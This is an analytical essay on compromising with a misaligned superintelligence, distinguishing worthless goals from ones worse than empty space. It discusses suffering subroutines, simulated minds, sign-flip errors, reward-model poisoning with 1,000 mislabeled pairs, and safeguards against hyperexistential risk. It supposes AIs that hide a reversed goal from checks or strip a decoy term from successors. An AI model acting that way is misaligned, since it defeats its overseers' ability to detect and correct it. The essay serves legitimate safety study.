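# Worthless and Actively Harmful Goals in Compromise with a Misaligned Superintelligence

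## What separates worthless goals from disvaluable ones?

Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, from scientific creativity to social skills. A superintelligence is misaligned if its goals are not the ones humans would want it to have. Most writing about misaligned superintelligence is about how to avoid building one. A smaller literature considers what happens if one already exists alongside another superintelligence that acts on human values, and neither can easily remove the other. The two then have to divide up everything they can reach, or fight over it. There may be a great deal to divide. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites an estimate that humanity could eventually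 colonize tens of millions of galaxies.

Here, "the human side" means humanity and its superintelligence, and "the rival" means the misaligned superintelligence. The human side cedes resources when it hands them to the rival or leaves them uncontested as part of an agreement.

The case for dividing resources is easiest to see when each party merely has no use for what the other wants. The LessWrong wiki entry *Value Handshakes* reproduces a story by the blogger Scott Alexander in which humans have built an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in Andromeda have built one that wants thumbtacks. If the AIs fight, either could lose everything. Both would have to use resources for weapons that could have gone into paperclips or thumbtacks, the winner might be left too weak to face a third party, and the loser might wreck the universe before it is defeated. Both can probably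 also predict who would win, so they don't need to fight to find out. They instead split the universe, or merge into one AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in proportion to the odds of victory, say 60 to 40. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) makes a similar argument about factions with different values. It adds that shares in such a bargain depend on power, whether or not anyone thinks that is fair, and that a bargain is easiest to reach before the first self-copying probes leave for other stars.

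Alexander's AIs have the advantage that neither objects to what the other makes. To the paperclip AI, a galaxy of thumbtacks is no worse than an empty one. But humans may see what a misaligned superintelligence makes as worse than nothing.

### Unused resources as the zero point

A rival's goals are worthless if fulfilling them is, by human standards, no better and no worse than leaving the same resources unused, and disvaluable if fulfilling them is worse than that. Filling a galaxy with paperclips is the usual example of a worthless goal, and filling one with minds in torment is a clear example of a disvaluable goal.

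The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment in which Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose top goal, through a mistake by well-meaning programmers, is to make paperclips. It therefore converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* credits the first mention to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant an AI whose makers gave it some quite different goal and whose internal processes settled on an arbitrary one, though many readers take the story as a warning about machines that follow instructions too literally. The dispute hardly matters for dividing galaxies, and paperclips suit the story because almost nobody has feelings about them.

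The same entry describes the maximizer's goal as one that humans would consider "almost worthless". The "almost" leaves some room for argument, for instance about what the factories might do to any minds that run them. But most of this literature assigns the typical misaligned future a value of zero. "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky's essay on the website Read the Sequences, says that human value has many dimensions and that losing just one can mean "the Future becomes null", which is worse than a good future but not negative in value.

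Sotala and Gloor argue that a future can have negative value, not just no value. They note that discussions of superintelligence have mostly dealt with two outcomes, human extinction and what they call value extinction, where some form of humanity may survive but an AI runs the future on values that all present-day humans would consider worthless. Both are usually assumed to leave a future with no value. To show how a future could be worse than that, they use a simplified calculus in which a predominantly happy life counts +1, never existing counts 0 and a predominantly unhappy life counts −1. If the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones, the outcome is worse than nobody existing at all. The calculus is crude, since it ignores how happy or unhappy anyone is, and many moral views don't allow adding lives up this way. But it correctly gives a score of 0 to both an empty galaxy and a galaxy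 of paperclips, and only a populated galaxy can score lower.

A future can have value "by human lights" even if humans wouldn't build it for themselves. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this view in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They judge futures by broad cosmopolitan values, which have room for weird alien civilizations and for minds that run on transistors. A rival that filled its share with strange but flourishing creatures would therefore not have worthless goals in the sense used here. However, Yudkowsky and Soares expect the galaxies that a misaligned superintelligence remakes to be "empty and lifeless".

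### Two comparisons that look similar

Comparing a rival's use of resources with leaving them unused is easy to confuse with comparing it with what humans would have done with them. The second comparison measures opportunity cost. By that standard, every galaxy the rival gets is a loss unless the rival would use it at least as well as humans would. A galaxy of paperclips falls short of a galaxy of flourishing people, and so does a galaxy of people who are only mildly content, even though the latter is still worth having. People who call a paperclip future a catastrophe often have opportunity cost in mind, along with the deaths, which are a separate matter.

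*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, uses both standards and keeps them separate. It measures a future's value on a scale from near-term extinction to eutopia, a future at least 90 percent as good as the best that humanity could feasibly reach. A future that achieves 10 percent of what was possible has lost most of its potential but is still better than extinction. Extinction, the zero on this scale, is close to the zero in the definitions above but not identical, because extinction kills everyone alive, which leaving a distant galaxy unused does not do.

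The other comparison is with the disagreement outcome, which is what each party can expect if they reach no deal. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, which examines how groups with different values might divide the cosmos by trade, notes that the result of bargaining depends sensitively on this outcome. Comparing a deal with the disagreement outcome shows whether the deal is worth signing, but not whether the rival's goals are worthless or disvaluable, because a deal can give a rival the means to do something horrible and still be much better than losing a war to that rival.

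Tomasik's scores for victory and defeat don't show whether the losing side misses out on something good or has to live with something bad. He imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems with all the suffering in them, racing against animal welfarists, who want to end that suffering. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning control of the future, and he scores victory as 100 and defeat as 0, so fighting is worth 50 to each side. A compromise that each side values at 60 is then better for both. But to the welfarists, defeat means a future full of animals in pain, which they presumably think worse than no animals at all, so their 0 is only the bottom of Tomasik's scale. This is fine for his purpose, since moving the zero never changes which option has the higher expected value.

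### A hundred galaxies

Suppose the parties can reach 100 galaxies, and each is worth +1 if the human side uses it and 0 if nobody does. Suppose also that these values add up, which some moral views deny. With no rival, the human side would get a total value of 100.

Suppose a civilization has 100 galaxies and values each one it keeps at 1. If it cedes 10 to a paperclip maximizer, those 10 contribute nothing and the total is 90. If it cedes 10 to a rival whose use of a galaxy is worth −3, the total is 90 − 30 = 60. The −3 is arbitrary, but any negative number would bring the total below 90.

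Now add the option of destroying the 10 galaxies so that nobody can use them. The total is 90. Against the paperclip maximizer this gains nothing, so the human side has no reason to prefer rubble to paperclips. Against the harmful rival it gains 30. The human side would even do better to burn those 10 galaxies and 29 of its own than to let the rival have the 10, because 61 is more than 60. (Destruction may of course not be on offer. A rival strong enough to demand 10 galaxies is unlikely to accept their ashes.)

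Suppose the disagreement outcome is a war that each side has an even chance of winning, and the winner takes all 100 galaxies undamaged. The war's expected value is 50 against the paperclip maximizer (the average of 100 and 0) and −100 against the harmful rival (the average of 100 and −300). Ceding 10 galaxies is much better than fighting in both cases, and the margin is larger with the harmful rival, at 160 rather than 40. In this simple setup, ceding a tenth of the galaxies beats fighting either rival whenever the human side's chance of winning is below 90 percent. A war that destroyed galaxies would make the calculation more complicated.

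Letting the harmful rival get the 10 galaxies in the deal is worse than if those galaxies had never existed, but it is still better than fighting.

### Goals, side effects and conduct

The distinction between worthless and disvaluable goals depends on what a rival wants for its own sake, not on what it does to get it. The paperclip maximizer is the standard example of how a rival's aims can differ from the harm it does in pursuing them. It bears humans no malice, but kills them because they stand on, and consist of, material it can use. LessWrong's entry on the maximizer concludes that an AI nobody specifically programmed to be benevolent would be almost as dangerous to humans as one designed to be malevolent. That claim is about danger, which comes from what the AI does in pursuit of its goal.

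Yudkowsky and Soares also make this distinction. They call wiping out humanity a grotesque tragedy in its own right, and give the emptiness of the galaxies afterwards as a further objection. In a parable by Soares in the same piece, a superintelligence burns every human for fuel, tears apart the stars of fledgling alien civilizations, and then builds galaxy after galaxy of puppet shows with no audience. The killing is monstrous, but the puppet shows are only pointless. If the AI had built them in galaxies it found empty and left everyone else alone, their pointlessness would be the only objection.

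The opposite combination is also possible. A rival that wanted suffering for its own sake could keep to a treaty, never cross the border or harm anyone now alive, and fill its own galaxies with minds it made in order to hurt them. A peace agreement mostly restricts conduct. If the rival honours it, killing on the way to the goal is no longer a concern, and we only have to judge what happens inside the ceded galaxies, including side effects such as worker minds that suffer because suffering makes them work better.

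Threats can give an agent with worthless goals a reason to do harm. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Alice threatens to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob, who cares about them, hands over resources for uses he finds valueless. Alice doesn't care about animals and has no interest in their suffering as such. Her goals are worthless to Bob, but if she expects him to give in, she has a reason to do something he regards as much worse than nothing. A paperclip maximizer would be in the same position if the human side gave in to threats. This is a large part of why Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that a future with unprevented threats could end up "worse than nothing", even though those making the threats may not want that outcome.

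### Hyperexistential risk

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, drew a similar line for a different purpose, which was engineering. He defined a hyperexistential risk as an AI whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argued that most simple goals would lead an AI to rearrange the universe in a way that merely kills us, whereas a fate worse than death requires an AI that picks out particular, very bad outcomes. Few possible AIs do this, so designers can stay far from them, including from the near misses that come close to human values but get something badly wrong.

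His line is a little lower than the one between worthless and disvaluable goals, because it counts everyone's death along with the paperclips. Imagine an AI that leaves everyone on Earth alive and fills one remote planetary system with mildly miserable minds. Leaving that system empty would have been better, so the goal is disvaluable, but most people would surely prefer this outcome to extinction and paperclips. If the AI instead filled whole galaxies with torment, the gap between the two lines would matter little, at least for those who add up harms, because the deaths of everyone now alive would be a small part of the total.

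A more important difference for bargaining is that Yudkowsky's term applies to whole outcomes. The deal that gives 10 galaxies to the harmful rival has a total value of +60, which is far from a hyperexistential catastrophe, but each of those 10 galaxies is worse than an empty one. Someone who checked only whether the future as a whole was worse than death and paperclips would approve the deal without noticing the harmful galaxies.

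It is hard to say whether, and how much, the human side should take differences between kinds of goals into account. Practical proposals already treat the kind of goal as important. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers offering misaligned AIs compensation for cooperating with their developers. It looks for AIs with preferences that humans can satisfy with few resources, and puts the most weight on the AI not wanting humans to do things they find "deeply abhorrent".

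Ceding 40 galaxies to a paperclip maximizer also leaves a total of 60, the same as ceding 10 to the harmful rival. If only the total matters, the two deals are equally bad, and the abhorrence of the rival's goal carries no extra weight. Ceding a galaxy to a maker of suffering would then differ from ceding one to a maker of paperclips only in losing four times as much value. Many people would reluctantly accept the paperclip deal but refuse the other. They may think that whoever hands over the 10 galaxies shares the blame for what the rival does there, which would make the concession a form of complicity. Or they may just be reacting to the word "suffering" and forgetting the 30 extra galaxies of good lives that the paperclip deal gives up.

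## Would a universe of paperclips be worth exactly nothing?

Scoring a galaxy of paperclips at exactly 0 assumes that nobody in it can be pleased or hurt. That isn't obvious, because a superintelligence that turns galaxies into paperclips is a mind of some sort, and it would probably build many lesser minds to help it.

### Two dead worlds

*Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* (2013), a LessWrong post by DataPacRat, asks readers to choose between two disasters. In the first, all life and intelligence in the solar system, and presumably the rest of the universe, dies except for one AI that makes paperclips. In the second, the AI dies as well. Humanity is gone either way, so any preference has to be based on the AI itself or what it goes on to do. DataPacRat also asks readers who prefer the paperclipper what they would trade it for: a single bacterium, a self-sustaining population of trilobites,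 or one of australopithecines, early relatives of humans.

Humans are absent from both of DataPacRat's worlds, so comparing the two avoids a dispute about how bad extinction is. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) describes three families of views. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. Further-loss views also count the loss of whatever humanity would have gone on to do. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, though most of them still object to killing anyone. These views differ on how a paperclip future compares with a human one, but people who hold any of the three could agree that the paperclips add no value.

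The people who replied did not agree. Some preferred the paperclipper. One saw it as a memorial, since paperclips are a human invention. Another expected it to solve hard problems in physics and logistics, which one might want a descendant of humanity to do. A third pointed out that it might do well on several theories of welfare. On desire theories, a life goes well when whoever lives it gets what they want, and the paperclipper would get its paperclips. On objective-list theories, things such as knowledge are good for whoever has them, and the paperclipper would know a lot. On hedonism, which counts only pleasure and pain, the answer depends on what kind of mind is best at making paperclips. This commenter thought the AI's existence was better than nothing, but far from the best use of the resources.

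Others saw no difference between the worlds, including one person who assumed that the AI would have no feelings. Somebody else described two barren planets, one with replicas of every museum and library on Earth buried where nobody will ever look. Someone replied that they would choose the planet with the replicas, but wouldn't pay five dollars for it. By that reasoning, paperclips that nobody will ever find can't be worth much either.

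The commenters who preferred the fully dead world had several reasons. The paperclipper might stop life from arising again, or run simulations of its ancestors. It might also be miserable, since a maximizer that had converted the whole reachable universe could still want paperclips in universes it can't reach. One person compared the paperclipper to a cow that wants to be eaten, and thought its life was not worth living even if it enjoyed it.

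Some of these reasons matter less when the parties are dividing galaxies, because the human side can only choose how many galaxies the rival gets, not whether it exists. The memorial will be there regardless, and so, probably, will most of the scientific triumphs. If an AI's unsatisfied desires count against the world, the argument from frustrated desires actually favors giving it another galaxy, since that would leave slightly fewer of them unsatisfied. That argument may be a reason to regret that the rival exists, but it's no reason to think a ceded galaxy is worse than an empty one.

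The worry about preventing life still applies, because an unused galaxy might not stay empty. Suppose it has a 2 percent chance of producing a civilization as valuable as a human one. If a human civilization is worth 1, the unused galaxy is worth 0.02 in expectation, so turning it into paperclips, worth 0, is slightly worse than leaving it alone. But the galaxy's expected value could also be negative. Commenters pointed out that new life might be no more humane than the paperclipper, and evolution would cause a lot of animal suffering before producing a civilization.

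A few people hoped that the paperclipper would turn into something better, because its distant parts might drift away from the original goal, much as organisms mutate. Others replied that a superintelligence can store its goal with error correction and has strong reason to, because an AI that stops wanting paperclips will make fewer of them. This seems right for a competent maximizer, so there is little reason to expect its galaxies to become more valuable over time.

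### Workers that can suffer

A more serious reason to doubt that the value would be zero is that a paperclip maximizer might cause enormous suffering without intending to. Sotala and Gloor describe how this could happen through "suffering subroutines", their term for parts of a larger system, such as worker robots or software agents, that can suffer.

An AI that operates across many star systems needs workers that can handle surprises, and something has to steer those workers away from damage and failure. In animals, pain does this. Since evolution arrived at pain, pain may be the simplest solution. If it is also the cheapest way to control a robot, then an AI that cares only about paperclips will use it. Humans might hesitate because they evolved empathy, but Sotala and Gloor point out that the reasons for which empathy evolved may not apply to a superintelligence that has no equals to get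 along with. Nothing would then count against the cheap design, and the AI could copy it across its whole territory. (A rival that has just made a deal with the human side does have an equal to get along with, so this step is weaker in a compromise than after a takeover.)

The workers' good moments might not make up for the bad ones. Sotala and Gloor base this concern on a hypothesis from the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson. She suggested that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing or attacking, while positive ones encourage open-ended activity like play, which builds an individual's skills and relationships. An AI running a command economy would want the specific responses but might have little use for workers who build their own skills and relationships, so it could give them fear and distress without joy.

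This story is coherent, but every step is only a possibility. The step from evolution to engineering looks weakest, because evolution had to modify existing animals, while a superintelligence can design a control system from scratch. Sotala and Gloor themselves mention David Pearce's proposal for minds motivated by "gradients of bliss", without any suffering. They also leave open which systems can suffer. An indifferent AI would probably create huge numbers of sufferers by accident if simple algorithms can suffer, but sufferers might be rare if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model.

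In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik finds it plausible that robot workers would feel something like stress or fear if they navigate and avoid danger with algorithms similar to those of animals. Even without physical pain, a robot that cared about its maker's goal could be distressed about losing its head because it could no longer help make paperclips.

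But Tomasik also gives a reason to expect few such robots. Setting up a factory on an unfamiliar planet takes flexible intelligence, but running it afterwards may only need simple machines that repeat the same steps, with no predators, hunger or conflict. He quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who argues that a superintelligence might do better without consciousness, since consciousness in humans seems to accompany new tasks that need attention, and little would be new to a superintelligence. Tomasik disagrees with some of her reasoning but is sympathetic to her conclusion for finished factories. If this is right, most of the suffering would happen during construction, which would be very short compared with the billions of years that the galaxy then holds inert paperclips.

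### Simulated minds

Research might cause more suffering than manufacturing. Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for cases where an AI harms minds that exist inside its own computations. In an example Sotala and Gloor take from him, an AI simulates humans in enough detail that the simulations are conscious, puts them in various situations to learn about psychology and sociology, and then destroys them.

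A paperclip-making AI might simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how often intelligence arises, and so whether it should expect to meet other civilizations. Such a simulation could repeat much of the animal suffering in Earth's history. An AI negotiating with humans also has a reason to simulate them in detail, since this could help it predict what they will accept and whether they will keep their word.

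On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik observes that a paperclip maximizer would have no intrinsic inhibition against simulating humans and animals in unbearable pain as part of some useful computation. This follows almost directly from the AI valuing only paperclips. It is much harder to tell whether such computations would be useful, since an AI that understands minds well enough might predict them with models too abstract to feel anything.

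Limits on computing power don't settle the matter either. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik doubts that a computer smaller than a planet could simulate that planet in full physical detail. He therefore expects an AI to use coarse simulations and save the detail for what matters, such as the cells of any organisms that emerge. This isn't very reassuring, because the AI would save computation on things that can't suffer, such as rocks and oceans, while still simulating in detail the organisms that perhaps can.

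Tomasik also puts numbers on these possibilities, which he describes as made up. In arbitrary units, he gives a paperclip maximizer −20 for suffering among robots and other subsystems, −80 for experiments and simulations, and perhaps −10 for strange projects that humans would be unlikely to try. He adds −100 for the chance that the AI finds a way to make the universe larger or longer-lasting, with more suffering in it, which brings the total to −210. His figures for a future run by human-inspired AI come to about −228, partly because humans might run many simulations for their own sake and some humans are sadists.

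Those totals count only suffering, so they don't mean that a human future is worse overall. We also can't use them to work out how far below zero a paperclip galaxy would be on a scale where a human galaxy is +1. They do show where Tomasik expects the suffering to come from. Excluding the speculation about new physics, less than a fifth of it comes from workers and other subsystems, and most of the rest comes from research.

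### Could the paperclip makers be happy?

If minds can suffer as a by-product of making paperclips, presumably they can also be happy that way. This is one reason some people who think about AI reject the assumption that a future run by unaligned AI would be worthless. A mind with a pointless goal could still have a good life, because the satisfaction of achieving the goal counts for something, as it does when a human completes a stamp collection. Consciousness may also be fairly common among complex minds. Octopuses and humans both seem to have it, although their last common ancestor was a very simple animal that lived more than 500 million years ago.

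Literal paperclips may also be a poor guide to what AIs will want. An AI that learned mostly from human writing has absorbed human ideas about what is valuable, so its goals might resemble ours more than a random goal would. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* treats it as possible, but not certain, that an AI that seized power would have very alien values and "do nothing of value". Others argue from the golden rule that if we would want a powerful alien civilization to let us flourish in our own way, perhaps we should feel some of the same goodwill towards an alien AI.

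The best reply to the argument about happiness is that an AI's welfare and its goals are different things. An AI may have feelings we ought to care about and still want to fill the universe with junk. What happens in a distant galaxy depends mostly on what its owner is trying to do there. A civilization that tries to create good lives will probably create far more of them per galaxy than a paperclip factory does by accident. If the ratio is a million to one, and the civilization's galaxy is worth 1, then the happiness in the factory raises the value of its galaxy from 0 to 0.000001. The million is invented, but the ratio would have to be surprisingly small for accidental happiness to matter much.

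An AI trained on human writing can know exactly what people mean by kindness without wanting to be kind. If its goals do resemble human ones, it isn't a paperclip maximizer, and we would have to judge what it actually makes. The golden rule may be a reason to treat the AI well, but it doesn't make paperclips valuable.

Large numbers of happy minds might also add less value than their number suggests. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill described a "saturation view", on which variety has value in itself and further copies of the same kind of life add less and less. On that view, a galaxy with a trillion identical contented factory supervisors may be worth little more than a planet with a few. The view is new, and people who judge outcomes by total welfare will reject it.

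We may never be able to check what the workers feel. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that we may never eliminate our uncertainty about whether AIs have wellbeing, and that it would be wrong to lower an AI's wellbeing without a benefit that makes up for it. A superintelligence on the human side would presumably know more than we do about which systems can suffer. But part of the uncertainty is about what welfare consists of, and intelligence alone might not resolve that.

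### When zero is close enough

The claim that a galaxy of paperclips is worth exactly nothing could easily be false if taken literally. If we add up welfare, a single miserable robot would make an otherwise lifeless galaxy worse than an empty one, and a single contented robot would make it better. The practical question is how far from zero the total is likely to be.

A simple model helps here. Let *f* be the fraction of a galaxy's resources that goes into running minds that can feel. Let *w* be the average value of those minds per unit of resources, on the scale where the human side's use of resources scores +1. The value of the galaxy is then

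*v* = *f* × *w*.

Suppose that a thousandth of each ceded galaxy runs feeling minds, and that these are as bad, unit for unit, as human lives are good. Then *f* is 0.001, *w* is −1 and *v* is −0.001. If the human side has 100 galaxies and cedes 10, the total is 89.99 instead of 90, so treating the rival's goal as worthless is a good approximation. If the suffering is a thousand times as intense, *v* is −1 and the total falls to 80, because each ceded galaxy lowers it by 2 instead of 1. The approximation therefore holds only if feeling minds are rare and their suffering is not intense enough to offset their rarity.

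It also matters whether the suffering grows with the rival's territory. The number of worker minds probably does grow with each galaxy the rival gets. The amount of research may not, because an AI studying how often civilizations arise doesn't have to repeat the work in every galaxy. Suppose the rival's simulations do 5 units of harm however much territory it gets. Ceding 10 galaxies then leaves the human side with a total of 85, and ceding 20 leaves it with 75. Each extra galaxy ceded still lowers the total by 1, just as it would if the rival's goals were strictly worthless. If Tomasik is right that research would cause most of the suffering, zero might be a better estimate of the value of an additional ceded galaxy than of the rival's whole future.

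Sotala and Gloor mention the intuition that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Someone who holds it can't dismiss a tormented simulated mind just because it uses a tiny part of a galaxy, and would want to know whether the paperclip maker runs any such minds at all.

Finally, the accuracy of the approximation depends on what the rival is making. Paperclips need no computation once they exist, so a rival that makes them has little reason to keep minds around. Tomasik notes that most uncontrolled AIs wouldn't want literal paperclips, and that some would want things that require constant computation. For example, a rival might want to run every possible history of life on Earth, over and over, for the sake of completeness. It would have no interest in suffering, but it would use nearly all of its galaxies to simulate animals that starve or get eaten, so treating its goal as merely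 worthless would be a serious mistake.

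## How could a rival come to want something worse than paperclips?

An AI with roughly random goals would have little reason to care how anyone feels. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, thinks an uncontrolled AI's goals are unlikely to involve sentient beings directly, unless its designers modelled it on the brain. Any suffering it caused would then be a by-product, such as the distress of workers in a paperclip factory. A goal that is itself worse than an empty galaxy will usually be about minds, and an AI would most likely get such a goal from humans. It might have reversed or distorted human values, or it might learn malice from the many examples in human writing.

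### A reversed sign

On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes a toy case called SignFlip. Engineers give an AI a function *V* that perfectly describes human values by assigning a number to every possible future, and tell it to maximize *V*. Then a cosmic ray flips a sign in the AI's memory, and it maximizes −*V* instead. It spreads to every galaxy it can reach and fills them with whatever humans consider most terrible. The more accurately the engineers specified *V*, the worse the result, because the AI can identify more precisely what humans would find worst. If someone had persuaded humanity to care about insects, the AI would also create astronomical numbers of tormented ants.

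Tomasik hopes that SignFlip is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory can fix bits flipped by cosmic rays, and independent teams could check each other's work for human sign errors. But people do make such errors. In 2016, hackers sent a fake security warning to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and an aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether it was real. The man who replied says he meant to type "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". The hackers got into Podesta's account, though a correct reply or even gibberish would have done no harm.

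OpenAI made a sign error of its own in 2019. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an attempt to train a language model to continue snippets of fiction in a positive and happy tone. Human labelers chose the best of four continuations, a separate model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. A model that chases reward can drift into nonsense that happens to score well, so the researchers added a penalty for straying from ordinary text. Let ρ(*y*|*x*) be the original model's probability of continuing the text *x* with *y*, let *r* be the reward, and let β be the strength of the penalty. Ideally, the trained model produces *y* with a probability proportional to

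ρ(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β).

It therefore writes the kind of thing the original model might have written, but favors what people like.

A code change then introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The model therefore kept to natural English and favored what people liked least, as if the exponent in the formula had become −*r*/β. The labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training, so they noticed only when it had finished.

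The instruction meant to keep explicit text out steered the model towards it, so the incident resembles SignFlip. However, the output was so obviously wrong that anyone who looked at it would have stopped the run, and the researchers suggested giving every labeler the power to do so. A reversed superintelligence would have to get past similar checks while it was still too weak to resist. Either the sign would have to flip late, or the AI would have to hide the flip.

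Bad data can also reverse a reward. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained two reward models, which are models that score a language model's answers during training. They used 1,000 pairs of answers, all from medicine or all from finance, in which the harmful answer was marked as the better one. They then tested the models on pairs from eight fields, including law, sports and relationships. Before this training, one of the reward models had never preferred the harmful answer. Afterwards it preferred the harmful answer in 88 percent of pairs when trained on medicine, and in more than 95 percent when trained on finance. A control model trained to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers chose the harmful answer in under 10 percent.

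This isn't a full reversal of human values, though. An exact −*V* would have scored the harmful answer higher in every pair. On more open-ended questions, the same reward model did so in only 17 percent of pairs after the medical training and 37 percent after the financial training, and on a question about historical figures it almost never did.

### Keeping designs away from the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky defined hyperexistential risk to state the rule that an AI's design should be far from any design that would lead to something worse than death and paperclips. An AI that maximizes *V* breaks this rule, since it is only a minus sign away from one that maximizes −*V*. It also gives blackmailers an obvious threat, the future with the lowest *V*.

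One apparent fix is to give the AI the utility function *U* = *V* + *W*, where *W* is a decoy. According to *W*, the worst possible event is someone writing a particular meaningless string on paper. If the sign of *U* flips, the AI covers the universe with paper bearing that string, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. A blackmailer would also threaten to write the string instead of threatening torture.

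Yudkowsky explains that this wouldn't work because a capable AI will probably rewrite itself or build a successor. Nobody would have a reason to write the string if the AI's utility function didn't mention it, so the AI can best prevent anyone from writing it by leaving *W* out of the successor. The successor then maximizes only *V*, and flipping the sign of its utility function would again be disastrous.

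A more complicated version uses an event that humans don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway, such as a rare arrangement of pebbles. Deleting *W* wouldn't prevent the pebbles from falling that way, so the AI has a reason to keep *W*. But the weights now have to be set so that the AI spends only a little effort on preventing the arrangement, while a reversed AI would prefer arranging pebbles to tormenting people. This seems possible if the event is very easy to prevent and *W* counts for a lot, but it would be unpleasant to depend on choosing the weights correctly.

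Yudkowsky's preferred solution is to leave the dangerous information out of early AIs. Such an AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved. It would have no full description of human values and no description of the fates that people consider worse than death. If it learned from examples, the people labeling them would give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". Reversing the sign of the AI's goal would then not single out anything worse than paperclips. Early AIs therefore shouldn't try to learn all human values, because an AI that knows *V* can also work out what minimizes it.

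Staying far away from ordinary catastrophes is much harder than staying far away from the few designs that aim at something worse than death. Any AI powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that would destroy it, and Yudkowsky thinks the best we can do about this is to prevent the errors that lead from one to the other. Similarly, a calculator that correctly adds 17 and 17 is close in design to one that answers −34, but people don't worry much about that.

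Gloor suggests a different safeguard, a simple and unambitious backup goal that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety checks. It is difficult to choose checks that people with different values can accept, and to make sure they trigger the backup when they should.

Language models are an awkward case for Yudkowsky's rule because they learn from huge amounts of human writing, including detailed descriptions of torture and hell. Learning what people dread doesn't by itself give a model a goal close to −*V*. But Puri and Prakash needed only 1,000 examples to turn the two reward models' knowledge of what is harmful into a preference for it, at least when the models compared pieces of advice.

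### Minds that were meant to be happy

In another of Tomasik's examples, MisconfiguredMinds, humans ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible. The AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the brains it builds are a little abnormal, and the creatures suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia so severe that their lives are very bad. Gloor describes a very similar scenario, "miserable creatures", in which programming mistakes or loopholes turn conditions that were supposed to be good for sentient beings into bad ones, and the AI fills as much of the universe as it can with these beings. Both scenarios are near misses, in which an almost correct goal leads to a very bad result.

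The AI in MisconfiguredMinds has a disvaluable goal, even though it isn't malicious and may sincerely believe it is doing what it was asked to do. Unlike the suffering workers of a paperclip maximizer, the minds here are the product and will take up most of the galaxy. If running them takes 90 percent of a galaxy's resources, and they are a twentieth as bad per unit of resources as human lives are good, the galaxy is worth 0.9 × −0.05 = −0.045. That is 45 times as bad as a paperclip galaxy in which a thousandth of the resources runs minds as bad as human lives are good.

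Tomasik expects much less suffering per galaxy in MisconfiguredMinds than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause it. But here too, promoting good values could backfire. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so if the computation needed to simulate a brain is proportional to its number of neurons, an AI could simulate around 28 cows with the computation needed for one human. If people have taught the AI to care about cows, and a cow matters more than a twenty-eighth as much as a human, a universe of misconfigured cows contains more suffering than one of misconfigured humans.

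The safest values to give an AI depend on which mistake one expects. Classical utilitarianism counts happiness and suffering, and negative utilitarianism counts only suffering, but reversing either leads to as much suffering as possible. An AI that valued only happiness would be fairly safe if its values were reversed, because it would merely prevent happiness. In MisconfiguredMinds, however, the negative utilitarian AI is the safe one, because it never tries to fill the universe with happy minds.

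Near misses happen among humans too. Some Buddhists traditionally release captive animals out of compassion. Traders now trap birds to sell to people who will release them, and hunters then catch the same birds again. If nobody cared about birds, nobody would trap them for this purpose. Tomasik still presumes that human concern for animals prevents more suffering than it causes today.

### Can more alignment work increase the risk?

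Tomasik compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve, in which a tax raises no revenue at a rate of either 0 or 100 percent. If nobody works on alignment, the result is something like a paperclip maximizer, and near-miss risk is about zero because nobody aimed the AI at human values. If alignment work is perfect, the risk is also zero. The risk is highest somewhere in between, and whether a bit more work raises or lowers it depends on which side of the peak we are on.

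A toy model illustrates this curve. Let *e* be the amount of alignment work on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that *e* is also the probability that an AI's makers point it at human values, and the probability that, if they do, they get the details right. The chance of a near miss is then *e*(1 − *e*), which is 16 percent at *e* = 0.2, 25 percent at *e* = 0.5, and 16 percent at *e* = 0.8. But the chance of full success, *e*², rises from 4 percent to 25 percent to 64 percent. Someone who cares about good futures as well as bad ones would therefore prefer *e* = 0.8 to *e* = 0.2, even though the risk of a near miss is the same. Tomasik also notes that alignment has a large upside for many value systems, and that working specifically on avoiding near misses probably does more good than increasing or decreasing the total amount of alignment work.

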